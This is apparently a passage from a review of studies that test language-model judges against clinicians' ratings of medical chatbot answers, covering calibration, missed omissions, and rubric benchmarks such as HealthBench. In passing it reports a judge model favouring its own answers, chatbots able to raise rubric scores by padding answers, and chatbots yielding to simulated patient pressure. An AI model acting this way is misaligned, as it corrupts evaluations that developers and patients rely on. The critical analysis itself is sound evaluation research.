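The figure of 0.818 is not directly comparable with the physicians' own ICC of 0.867, reported in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), because the latter is for the panel's averaged scores. By the same formula, the ICC for a single physician would be about 0.48 if the panel had seven members. A fairer test replaced each physician in turn with the judge, and the panel's ICC did not change significantly.

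The study's design probably made high agreement easier. The team that developed the form wanted summaries of varied quality, so many of its prompts included instructions that encouraged mistakes. The two weaker models, which wrote half of the 200 summaries, received only prompts of this kind. A judge can tell good summaries from deliberately spoiled ones more easily than it can rank the output of several competent products. The confidence interval, 0.77 to 0.85, also looks too narrow. The calculation seems to treat each item's score as independent, but all the scores came from 40 summaries. With only 40 independent scores, the interval would run from about 0.66 to 0.90.

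Croxford and colleagues put a physician's rating at 600 seconds and an estimated $50, based on a consulting rate of $300 an hour, and the judge's at 22 seconds and 5 cents. The 600 seconds is realistic, since the physicians who tested the form took a median of about 10 to 11 minutes, presumably spending most of it reading the notes. Running the judge seven times, as in the main test, would cost about 35 cents, less than a hundredth of the physician's cost.

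### Strict scores in roughly the right order

Rouillard and colleagues tested their jury on harder material, the diagnoses of real patients in South African public hospitals. For each of 300 cases, two specialists studied the records, agreed on a diagnosis and wrote down their reasoning. They then compared one model's diagnosis with their own, and in 30 cases they also scored the treating doctors' diagnosis. They gave separate scores for the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives a doctor should consider at admission, the clinical reasoning and patient safety.

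The jury scored 3,334 diagnoses, which would have taken the specialists many months. The specialists had scored only 330 of these, so all the evidence for trusting the jury comes from that tenth.

On those 330, the jury was consistently stricter than the specialists. Its average scores were 0.9 points lower for the main diagnosis and for safety, 1.0 lower for reasoning and 1.3 lower for the alternatives. Individual judges gave exactly the same score as the specialists only 20% to 32% of the time. Croxford and colleagues, by contrast, found o3-mini lenient, so developers can't assume that LLM judges are lenient or strict without checking them on the task at hand.

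The jury may have been stricter than the specialists partly because it received only the two diagnoses and the reasoning behind them, while the specialists knew the whole case. A second panel of doctors re-scored 30 of the diagnoses with the same limited information as the jury, and also gave lower average scores than the specialists. On those 30, however, the jury's scores were still half a point to a full point lower than the second panel's.

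A strict judge can still rank answers in a similar order to specialists. The jury's rank correlation with the specialists was 0.68 for the main diagnosis, 0.66 for reasoning and 0.52 for the other two scores. The second panel's correlations were only 0.11 to 0.40, but these are very rough estimates because they are based on 30 diagnoses. The panel's 95% interval for the main diagnosis runs from 0.07 to 0.67.

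The jury was even better at ranking whole systems. Rouillard and colleagues compared the jury's ranking of eight sources of diagnoses with the specialists' ranking and found a Kendall correlation of 0.78, which means the two agreed on the order of about 25 of the 28 possible pairs. A hospital choosing between models could find such a ranking useful even if it did not trust the jury's scores for individual patients.

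### Calibrating a strict judge

If a judge is always about a point too low, adding a point would fix its average. But a judge may be too strict about poor answers and about right on good ones, so one correction will not suit every score. Isotonic regression is a more flexible method. It looks at answers that both the judge and the experts have scored, and finds a conversion from one scale to the other. The conversion *f* minimises the squared errors,

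Σ (expert's score − *f*(judge's score))²

on condition that *f* never falls as the judge's score rises. In this invented example, the judge gave each score to the same number of answers:

| Judge's score | Experts' average for those answers | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| **2** | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| **3** | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| **4** | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| **5** | 4.8 | 4.8 |

For judge scores of 1, 4 and 5, the calibrated score is the experts' average. The experts rated answers the judge had scored 2 slightly higher than those it had scored 3. The calibrated score can't fall as the judge's score rises, so the method merges these two groups and gives both their combined average of 3.1.

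Rouillard and colleagues fitted a separate conversion for each judge and each of the four scores, then averaged the three judges' calibrated scores. To test the method, they repeatedly fitted it on four-fifths of the 330 diagnoses and applied it to the remaining fifth. The average gap between the jury and the specialists fell to zero, and the Kendall correlation between their rankings of the eight sources rose slightly, to 0.82.

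Calibration does much less for individual scores. The jury's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) fell from between 1.4 and 1.7 points to between 1.0 and 1.3, which is still large on a five-point scale. Calibration also can't correct the order in which a judge ranks answers, because it can only stretch, squeeze or merge the scores. In the example, it also removes the lowest scores, so a developer who rejected every answer that scored below 2 would reject nothing after calibration. Any pass mark therefore has to be chosen again.

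The conversion applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of material that produced it. Rouillard and colleagues' sample included diagnoses from 23 models of very different quality, which should make their conversion more widely useful, but it would still need checking in another country or with another type of question.

### The comparison on severe errors

Rouillard and colleagues measured how often raters severely overrated the safety of dangerous diagnoses. They counted a severe error when the specialists had scored a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and another rater scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error in 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for the second panel of doctors. They estimate a probability of about 96% that the jury's true error rate is lower than the doctors'.

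The doctors' rate is based on very few cases. The jury's 4.2% is consistent with 4 errors in 95 dangerous diagnoses. The second panel re-scored only 30 diagnoses, dangerous or not, and these included only two of the nine disputed dangerous cases. Its 16.7% can therefore be at most 2 errors in 12, which has a 95% interval of about 2% to 48%.

The definition of a severe error also favours strict raters. A judge that gave every diagnosis the lowest possible score would never make a severe error, although it would be useless. The jury's safety scores were almost a point too low on average, which must have reduced its severe errors. The published rates use the scores before calibration, and raising those scores could produce more severe errors.

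Some of the errors counted against the jury came from a misreading by the specialists or from missing information. In one case, the specialists marked a diagnosis as dangerous because they thought it left out tuberculosis, but it included tuberculosis. In another, they were worried about how doctors would treat a stroke in a young patient, but the jury's prompt did not include the patient's age. A third looks more like the jury's own error, in which it focused on the correct main diagnosis and missed the risk from a wrong one at admission. The study gives good reason to think that the jury is no worse than a second panel at spotting danger, but 12 cases are too few to show that it is better.

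### Real questions from surgical patients

Collaco and colleagues tested a language-model judge on patients' conversations with a chatbot. Between March and August 2026, 112 Mayo Clinic patients exchanged 1,285 messages with a chatbot that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians independently classified each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

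They first decided whether the question was one the chatbot was meant to handle, then whether it had responded properly. The judge's prompt followed the same two steps. The team refined the prompt's wording on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then used it unchanged on the real ones.

The judge chose the same one of four labels as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, for a kappa of 0.85. Its estimate of the chatbot's overall accuracy was also very close, at 71.1% against the physicians' 72.2%. When the four labels are reduced to correct and incorrect, the results show how the judge might work as a filter:

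| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 878 | 35 | 913 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| **Total** | 928 | 357 | 1,285 |

If physicians had read only the 372 responses that the judge marked as incorrect, they would have read 29% of all responses and found 90% of the faulty ones. They would have missed the other 35 faulty responses, about one in every 26 that the judge passed. Whether that is acceptable depends on what was wrong with those 35. "Incorrect" covered dangerous advice, but also vague answers and cases where the chatbot had no information to offer. The last two are probably much easier to detect, so a judge could find 90% of all faults but a much smaller share of the dangerous ones.

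On the 50 responses that only the judge marked as incorrect, it differed from the physicians mostly in degree. It marked half of them as incorrect for lacking details, for example about timing or technique, that the physicians did not require. It marked another ten as incorrect because the chatbot had sent patients to the emergency services without addressing their concern. Some physicians might well agree with the judge on these.

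The chatbot and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they could make the same mistakes, although the clinical guidance in the judge's prompt should have reduced the risk. The confidence intervals are also somewhat too narrow because each patient contributed more than 11 exchanges on average, and exchanges with the same patient tend to be alike. Even so, the evidence is stronger than in most judge studies because the questions came from patients and the sample was large. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* provides some support from a similarly narrow task, checking facts in clinical summaries. Its jury agreed with a panel of physicians with a kappa of about 0.81, according to Collaco and colleagues.

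### When a newer model becomes the judge

Studies of language-model judges go out of date, as studies of chatbots do. Collaco and colleagues used a 2025 model to judge a chatbot that patients questioned in 2026. The newest judges that Li, Li and colleagues name are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since overtaken both. Newer models probably know more medicine, but they won't necessarily agree more closely with clinicians. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 when researchers had altered them.

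Rechecking a judge is much cheaper than rechecking a chatbot. When a developer replaces only the judge, the clinicians' ratings of the old answers are still valid, so the new judge can score the same set. At 5 cents a verdict, running a new judge on 330 expert-rated answers would cost $16.50 and take no clinician time. Clinicians need to provide new ratings only when medical guidance changes or chatbots begin to make different kinds of mistakes.

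## What language-model judges miss

The judge in the Mayo Clinic study could compare each answer with approved clinical guidance, but developers often give a judge only the question and the answer. To mark down the first answer about the sore knee, a judge without that guidance has to draw on its training for the fact that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, detect that the answer omits this, and give the omission more weight than any other. Studies that test judges without guidance have found much weaker agreement with clinicians.

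### Looking for unsafe omissions

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can spot answers that leave out information a patient needs to stay safe. They tried three kinds of rubric: a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale based on how much harm an omission could cause, and a checklist for each question, scored by the share of items the answer covered. They also tested versions of the two scales with scored examples and an instruction to search for missing information.

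Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (which has extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini judged two sets of answers. The first was 540 answers from MedExpert to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed the omissions in each answer and graded how serious they were. An answer counted as incomplete if any omission was moderate or worse, and 34% were incomplete. The second set was 1,281 answers from HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 checked against the physicians' criteria for each question. An answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than three-quarters of the criteria, and 77% were incomplete.

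The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the three judges, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Rubric | MedExpert | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Three-point scale** | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| **Three-point scale with examples** | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| **Five-point scale** | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| **Five-point scale with examples** | 0.49 to 0.55 | 0.59 to 0.64 |
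| **Checklist** | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.85 to 0.93 (circular) |

MedExpert is the fairer test because clinicians themselves rated its answers. With 540 answers, chance can move an AUC by about 0.05 in either direction, so even the best result, 0.56, is hard to tell from guessing. OpenBioLLM's biomedical training gave it no advantage on either dataset.

The HealthBench labels measure safety less directly. Every criterion counted equally, so an answer could omit one vital warning and still pass. The answers were also the ones HealthBench supplies as "ideal", so if 77% of them were incomplete, the standard probably covers more than a patient needs to stay safe.

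The high checklist scores on HealthBench are circular. GPT-4.1 produced the "correct" labels by checking each answer against the clinicians' list, and the judges then checked the same answers against the same lists. The judges' AUC of up to 0.93 therefore shows agreement among language models, rather than with clinicians, about whether an answer contains a given item. DeLucia and colleagues left these results out of their conclusions for this reason. On MedExpert, where a model had to write the checklist first, the judges did no better than chance.

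### More flags, but no better aim

The judges flagged many more answers as incomplete when their prompts included examples and told them to search for gaps. On HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale caught 84% of incomplete answers with these additions, up from 68%. But it also wrongly flagged about 66% of complete answers, up from about 37%, based on the precision figures that DeLucia and colleagues report. Its AUC fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62.

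Every answer omits something, so a judge that searches for gaps will find them in safe answers too. It also has to tell which gaps are dangerous, and the longer prompts did little to help with that. With the basic three-point scale, the judges missed the clinician's concern entirely in 77% of the incomplete answers they passed. With the longer prompt, that fell to 50%, but the share in which the judge identified the omission and rated it minor rose by 27 percentage points. When judges wrongly flagged complete answers, it was usually for a gap that the clinician considered inessential.

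Examples raised Llama's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 with the three-point scale on HealthBench, so DeLucia and colleagues' claim that examples never improved the AUC is a little too strong. Without examples, Llama had passed nearly everything.

A developer who looked only at F1, which combines precision and recall, could mistake extra flags for better judgement. The highest F1 on HealthBench, leaving out the circular results, was 0.83. A judge that flagged every answer would have scored 0.87, because most of the answers were incomplete. On MedExpert, GPT-5 Mini with a checklist flagged practically all 540 answers, which gave it perfect recall but an AUC of 0.50 and no value as a filter.

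### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when a language-model judge and a clinician both rate an answer incomplete, they may do so because of different omissions. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini compare the judge's and clinician's explanations in 8,725 such cases. The main concern was the same in only 24.6% of them. The concerns partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%.

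The clinician who reviewed an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy objected that it did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The language-model judge instead flagged that the answer did not say when to stop exercising and seek care, or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that can make lifting unsafe. An automatic rewrite based on the judge's explanation would still lack the warning the clinician wanted.

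The 24.6% comes from a lenient test, since a judge counted as agreeing if it named the clinician's gap, even if it also listed ten irrelevant ones. However, a language model made the comparison, guided by a few examples the researchers had labelled. DeLucia and colleagues also don't say how often two clinicians would cite the same omission. Two obstetricians reviewing the weightlifting answer might well name different gaps, so the figure shows that a shared verdict can mislead, but not that judges are worse than a second doctor at naming the gap the first one cited.

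### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on a wider range of qualities. They reused Rutunda and colleagues' collection of answers to Rwandan health workers' questions, and the six doctors' ratings of those answers on 11 criteria. Five judges received the same rating form, four examples with scores, and an instruction to ignore length. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the doctors on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

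| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 4 | Close to the doctors |
| **MedGemma** | 3 | Somewhat lenient |
| **GPT-5** | 2 | Harsh |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 1 | Very lenient |
| **GPT-OSS** | 0 | Somewhat lenient |

GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria and Gemini too lenient on eight. Gemini's odds of giving a higher score were nearly six times the doctors', and GPT-5's were a third. A jury that simply averaged all five judges' scores matched the doctors on only one criterion, although averaging might be expected to cancel out such opposite errors. The best jury, a weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma, matched on five, one more than Claude alone. That result may be optimistic, because the team chose the weights to fit the doctors' scores on the same answers.

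Matching an average is also easier than judging individual answers. The rank correlation between a judge and a doctor averaged 0.24, compared with 0.37 between doctors and 0.51 between judges. The judges therefore agreed with one another more than the doctors did, but partly in ways the doctors did not share. The doctors had also discussed their larger disagreements, which raised their figure somewhat.

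Length explains some of the judges' shared scoring patterns. With each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by about a fifth for the doctors and GPT-5, more than doubled for Claude and more than tripled for Gemini, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content.

The judges failed most completely on demographic bias, meaning bias related to characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity or wealth. They gave virtually all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score, including some that the doctors had marked down. They did not fail this way on understanding local context, so ignorance of Rwanda is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bias can also be hard to see in a single answer. Advice that is less thorough for a woman than for a man may look normal until someone compares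 the two.

Most judges' scores differed more from the doctors' scores when the answers were in Kinyarwanda. The gap grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, while Gemini's apparent decline of 0.10 could be due to chance. GPT-OSS moved 0.13 points closer to the doctors, and the juries barely changed. The Kinyarwanda test used fewer and different questions, so language may not account for all of these differences.

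### Safety problems in counselling answers

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions that people had posted on a counselling forum. GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each one, and the team added the most popular answer by a therapist. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers without knowing their source, with five rating each answer, and marked the sentences that worried them. Nine language models then rated the same answers on the same criteria.

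Most of the judges gave higher scores than the professionals did, often rating the models' answers perfect or nearly perfect for factual consistency. The judges also missed much of the toxicity that the professionals saw, which here included dismissive or stigmatising language. All of the judges gave every source the lowest possible toxicity score, while the professionals gave the therapists' forum answers an average of 2.56 out of 5.

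The results for individual sentences are more worrying. Li, Yao and colleagues checked whether each judge flagged the sentences that at least two professionals had marked as toxic, as incorrect or as inappropriate medical advice. Most judges flagged none of the toxic or incorrect sentences, and even the better judges flagged only some of the inappropriate medical advice.

Part of the disagreement over medical advice may be about professional boundaries. The professionals objected when a chatbot recommended an antidepressant, and some also objected to suggestions of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, because they thought a professional should tailor these to the client. A language-model judge could follow the rubric closely and still label a suggestion of mindfulness harmless.

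The claim that the judges ranked the chatbots differently from the professionals is weaker. The main example is that the judges preferred Gemini to GPT-4 overall, while the professionals placed Gemini last among the models. But the professionals' averages were 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4, which is practically a tie.

In a larger study, *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases* (2026), Shi and colleagues compared more than 400 physicians with matched AI evaluators on anonymised cases from several medical centres. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in a brief account of the study in *AI Consilium*, report that the two groups' evaluations again differed substantially. They do not say which group was harsher, so their account supports the existence of a gap on real cases but does not help explain it.

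### Why other studies found good agreement

One possible explanation is that judges do well when the prompt contains what they need, and badly when they have to work out what is missing. The favourable studies by Croxford, Rouillard, Collaco and their colleagues mostly fit this explanation, because each gave the judge something to check the answer against. Apart from the circular checklists, the judges in the DeLucia, Williams and CounselBench studies had no such material for the answer they were judging.

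Judges do especially well when they only have to find or match something in a text. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from answers and checked whether a clinician's argument had changed a model's diagnosis. When a clinician checked its work, precision was at least 0.95 and recall at least 0.96. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician agreed with a judge's verdicts on diagnoses in 96.5% of 200 cases, and most disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be.

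Comparisons within one study are more convincing because the judges and the material stay the same. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. Two physicians and a jury of three models each classified 95 conversations. The jury agreed almost perfectly with each physician on whether the chatbot gave in (kappa 0.96 and 0.94). But the first physician gave five conversations a third label, "avoidance", and the second gave it to ten, while the jury never used it. The jury also classed more conversations as appropriate refusals than either physician did. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with model judges detecting what a chatbot did more easily than what it failed to do.

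*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* reports a similar pattern. Its lenient judges approved of a chatbot's handling of uncertainty at rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher than the stricter clinician did, and the gap was concentrated in cases that lacked the facts needed to settle the clinical question.

Judges also rarely decline to give a verdict. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, physicians abstained more often as questions became harder, while seven of the nine judges abstained in about 0.5% of cases or fewer. Yet the best judge agreed with the physicians almost as closely as the physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.69 against 0.71). High overall agreement can therefore hide a judge's failure to recognise doubtful cases.

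Some results fit this explanation less well. The toxic sentences in CounselBench and the irrelevant content in the Rwandan answers were in the text being judged. Zhao and colleagues' GPT-4 judge did only somewhat worse without a reference answer than with one. Having a reference also does not always make a judge accurate. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge that had the correct answers to 94 medical questions but whose scores were still off by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding scored examples reduced the error to 0.94, and detailed scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62.

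This suggests that a judge also needs to know the clinicians' standard, such as how serious a gap in an answer has to be before they deduct a point. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. A fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, was trained on 93 physician-scored answers about just two diagnostic cases, and its agreement with the physicians on other cases of that kind rose from 46% to 61%. Two cases can teach a model how a particular group of physicians awards points, but not much medicine. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable, and on another task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

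The favourable studies often had this advantage too. Croxford and colleagues, like Collaco and colleagues, refined their judges on separate material before the final test, while Williams and colleagues deliberately tested judges without refinement. So it is hard to tell how much of the good agreement came from the extra information and how much from the refinement. A useful experiment would have one judge look for omissions in the same answers with and without clinical guidance, and with and without refinement.

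### Weaker models, noisy labels and different statistics

Weak judges probably explain some of the unfavourable results. GPT-5 Mini did better than OpenBioLLM on HealthBench, and GPT-5 was the only judge in CounselBench whose ranking of the answers' sources resembled the professionals'. But Collaco and colleagues got excellent agreement from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is not especially powerful, and stronger models have done badly on harder tasks.

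Buckley and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as judges on five sets of clinical answers with published rubrics. On three sets, the best judge agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with one another, but no judge did so on all five. On one set, with a detailed 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 30% or fewer. Claude was the harshest judge on one set and the most lenient on another, so a single correction could not fix its scores.

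Feng and colleagues had even newer models repeat their physicians' side-by-side comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. The average rank correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Because there were only four systems to rank, a single swap changes these figures a lot, but they still give little reason to think newer models have solved the problem.

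Errors in the clinicians' labels could also make a good judge look bad. If a share *e* of the labels in each group is wrong, and the errors are random, then:

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − 2*e*) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Suppose a judge's true AUC is 0.85. If 20% of the labels are wrong, its measured AUC will be 0.71. To bring that down to 0.56, the best result on MedExpert, 41% of the labels would have to be wrong, which is close to labelling at random. Clinicians disagree a good deal, but probably not that much about which omissions are serious. Label noise is an even weaker explanation for the judges' results on CounselBench, where the professionals agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.83).

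Collaco and colleagues report 93% agreement, while DeLucia and colleagues report AUCs below 0.7. For a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is the average of the share of faulty answers it flags and the share of sound answers it passes. In Collaco and colleagues' study, these were 90% and 95%, for an AUC of about 0.92. The gap between the two studies therefore remains on a common scale, although "faulty" covered easier problems in one than in the other.

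In the Rwandan study, a judge that was always half a point too strict would fail Williams and colleagues' test on every criterion, even though calibration could correct its scores. The "four out of eleven" result therefore partly reflects how strict a judge is, which is easier to fix than poor judgement about individual answers.

### When the clinicians may be wrong

All these studies treat clinicians' ratings as the truth. Williams and colleagues question this, pointing out that a model might disagree with doctors because its judgement is better, as sometimes happens. The GPT-4o judge in *Artificial Authority* flagged that an answer about asthma included drugs that don't treat asthma, an error the human reviewers had missed. In the weightlifting example, the judge's point about when to seek care seems at least as important as the clinician's point about falling weights.

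Clinicians have biases too. The Rwandan doctors were more likely than the judges to favour answers written by other clinicians. Those answers may have suited local practice better, or the doctors may have recognised and preferred their colleagues' style.

This objection is strongest when a judge flags something that a clinician did not. Many of the "false alarms" in DeLucia and colleagues' study could be reasonable requests for more information, and another clinician might have agreed with some of them. The objection is much weaker when a judge gives every answer the same perfect score for bias or toxicity, because that score cannot separate good answers from bad ones, whatever the correct ratings are. The judges also disagree with each other. On the Rwandan answers, one of GPT-5 and Gemini is much harsher than the doctors and the other much more lenient, so they cannot both be right.

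Inconsistency among clinicians can't easily explain results close to chance. If a judge and a clinician can both sometimes recognise dangerous omissions, they should agree more often than chance, even if each makes many mistakes. An AUC near 0.5 means that at least one of them is detecting almost nothing, or that they are looking for different things.

Researchers could settle some of these disputes by showing each objection to a fresh group of clinicians without revealing whether a person or a model raised it. They could also check some omissions against a guideline. A judge that passes the first answer about the sore knee is wrong according to the NHS's advice on warfarin, no matter how many clinicians also missed the omission.

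## Rubrics written by clinicians and applied by machines

A language-model judge can check whether an answer contains a particular warning more easily than it can work out which warning is missing. In rubric scoring, clinicians therefore decide once what a good answer to a given question must contain, and a model checks each answer against their list. The man with the sore knee needs a warning about ibuprofen whichever chatbot he asks, so the model can use one clinician's list to check thousands of answers.

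Unlike these rubrics, the form used in Rwanda had the same 11 criteria for every question. A criterion like "warns against ibuprofen" leaves less to the rater's judgement than "no important omissions", but it is useful only for questions like this one, so clinicians have to write a new list for each case.

### From a list to a score

In HealthBench, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the answer should do, and negative points penalise something it should not. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives factual accuracy, appropriate escalation and following instructions as examples of what a criterion can cover. The model that does the marking, often called the grader, decides separately whether the answer meets each one. The score, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets it out, is:

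score = total points of the criteria met / total of all positive points

An invented rubric for the sore knee shows how this works:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| **Warns against ibuprofen** | +8 | Yes |
| **Gives the limit on paracetamol** | +5 | No |
| **Recommends paracetamol** | +4 | Yes |
| **Tells him to skip a dose of warfarin** | −6 | Yes |

The answer earns 8 + 4 − 6 = 6 points out of a possible 17, or 35%. Without the bad advice about skipping a dose, it would have earned 12 out of 17, or 71%. An answer can score below zero if it loses more points than it gains. HealthBench then averages the scores, counting each conversation equally however many criteria it has, and reports a negative average as zero.

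This formula, like the averages on ordinary rating forms, lets good points make up for dangerous ones. An answer that only recommended paracetamol would score 24%, less than the one that told the man to skip his warfarin.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations, so the text may be tidier than what patients type.

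The official grader is another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with a macro-F1 of 0.71. Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for criteria physicians marked as met and one for those they marked as not met, so a grader can't score well by marking everything as met.

HealthBench may now be of little use for choosing between models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, ran it on eight models, from the flagship GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. Their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points out of 100, so the project left HealthBench out of its index in November 2026 and used HealthBench Professional instead.

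### HealthBench Professional and the length of answers

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built HealthBench Professional for OpenAI from conversations between clinicians and chatbots. In each of its 525 cases, the model being tested has to write the next reply. The team included a large share of difficult cases to leave room for better models to score higher. It also adjusts every score for answer length.

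The adjustment is needed because, on most rubrics, an extra sentence can gain points by meeting a positive criterion and loses points only if it meets a negative one. A chatbot could therefore raise its score by listing every possible cause, test and precaution, whether or not the reader needed them.

The results in *InclusionMed* suggest that adjusting scores for length can change which model comes first. Before adjustment, Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on criteria for completeness (84% against 74%), practical usefulness (86% against 76%) and medical accuracy (77% against 76%). After adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scored higher in all six medical specialties. The most likely explanation for the change is that Claude's answers were longer, although GPT-6 Astra also did better on some smaller groups of criteria, such as communication. If so, the order of the leading models depends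 partly on how heavily the test penalises length, which is a judgement about how much a reader's time is worth.

Because each criterion covers one specific thing, rubric results can also show what models are bad at. The ten leading models in *InclusionMed* did worst on gathering and clarifying information, with a median score of 66%, against 80% for adapting advice to the setting. Clinicians who read chatbots' answers to patients had already noticed the same weakness, a failure to take a history.

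OpenAI used the new test to promote a product. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the clinicians' version of GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 and ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, while physicians working in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit, scored 43.7. OpenAI built both the test and the product, and the official grader was GPT-5.4 itself. Because the grader follows a list of criteria, any bias should be smaller than that of a judge without one, but the grader still has to decide whether a loosely worded answer meets a criterion.

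A rubric lists everything its writers would like to see in an answer. A doctor replying to a colleague may leave out whatever the colleague already knows, so the physicians could have scored low even if their advice was good.

### Testing a rubric against its author

A clinician may prefer one answer to another without being able to explain why. If the written criteria miss the reason, a machine that follows them perfectly will still choose the wrong answer. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this problem.

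The study evaluated Hyperscribe, software that listens to a medical visit and updates the patient's record. The 823 cases, mostly in primary care, psychiatry and oncology, consisted of 736 excerpts from visits by 168 patients and 87 invented cases. For each case, two of 20 clinicians separately read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the software, and picked the best and the worst. Each then wrote a weighted list of criteria, usually about five. No criterion carried negative points, but the grader could give partial credit.

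A language model then scored the best and worst notes three times each. A rubric passed only if the lowest score for the clinician's preferred note was higher than the highest score for the rejected one. For example, a rubric would pass if the preferred note scored 80, 84 and 82 and the rejected one scored 55, 60 and 78. If the 78 had been an 81, the rubric would fail, even though the averages would be far apart.

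The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, although the paper elsewhere gives 3,108. Some of the failures may have been early drafts. Others probably came from notes that were almost equally good, since one clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". Even so, the pass rate of just over half suggests that a clinician's written criteria often fail to reproduce the same clinician's preference. Teams that skip this check may unknowingly be using many rubrics that would fail it.

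Shah and colleagues kept 1,646 rubrics, two for each case. The preferred note typically scored 83 points higher than the rejected one on these rubrics, and they present this gap as evidence that the rubrics work. But they had thrown out every rubric that failed to separate the two notes, and the clinicians had seen both notes before writing the criteria. A harder test would check whether the existing rubrics rank new notes in the same order as clinicians do.

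The rubrics detected a change in the software without any clinician having to read the new notes. Across the first four versions, the median score stayed between 83% and 84%. It rose to about 95% in the fifth, when the developers updated the underlying language models, and stayed there.

Writing the rubrics took 919 hours, which would cost $91,900 at the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume. They put the cost at $29.50 for each rubric that passed, but the cost for each rubric they used is about $56, or 34 minutes of a clinician's time. In the work behind Croxford and colleagues' judge, physicians took 10 to 11 minutes to rate one hospital summary. At that speed, a rubric would start to save time at about the fourth note. Shah and colleagues scored 70 notes for each case.

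### Rubrics written by a model

Shah and colleagues also had o3, an OpenAI model, write a rubric for each case from the same transcript and history. The 823 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or roughly 2 cents each, less than a thousandth of the clinicians' cost. These rubrics did not have to pass the test with the best and worst notes.

To compare the two kinds, the team ranked ten notes per case with each rubric and measured how closely the rankings agreed, using Kendall's correlation:

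| Software versions | Median score | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First four** | 83% to 84% | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| **Last three** | 94% to 95% | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. About two-thirds of this convergence came from clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Their average correlation fell by about 0.12, while the average for o3 and a clinician rose by only 0.06. The result is therefore weaker support for letting a model write the criteria than it first appears.

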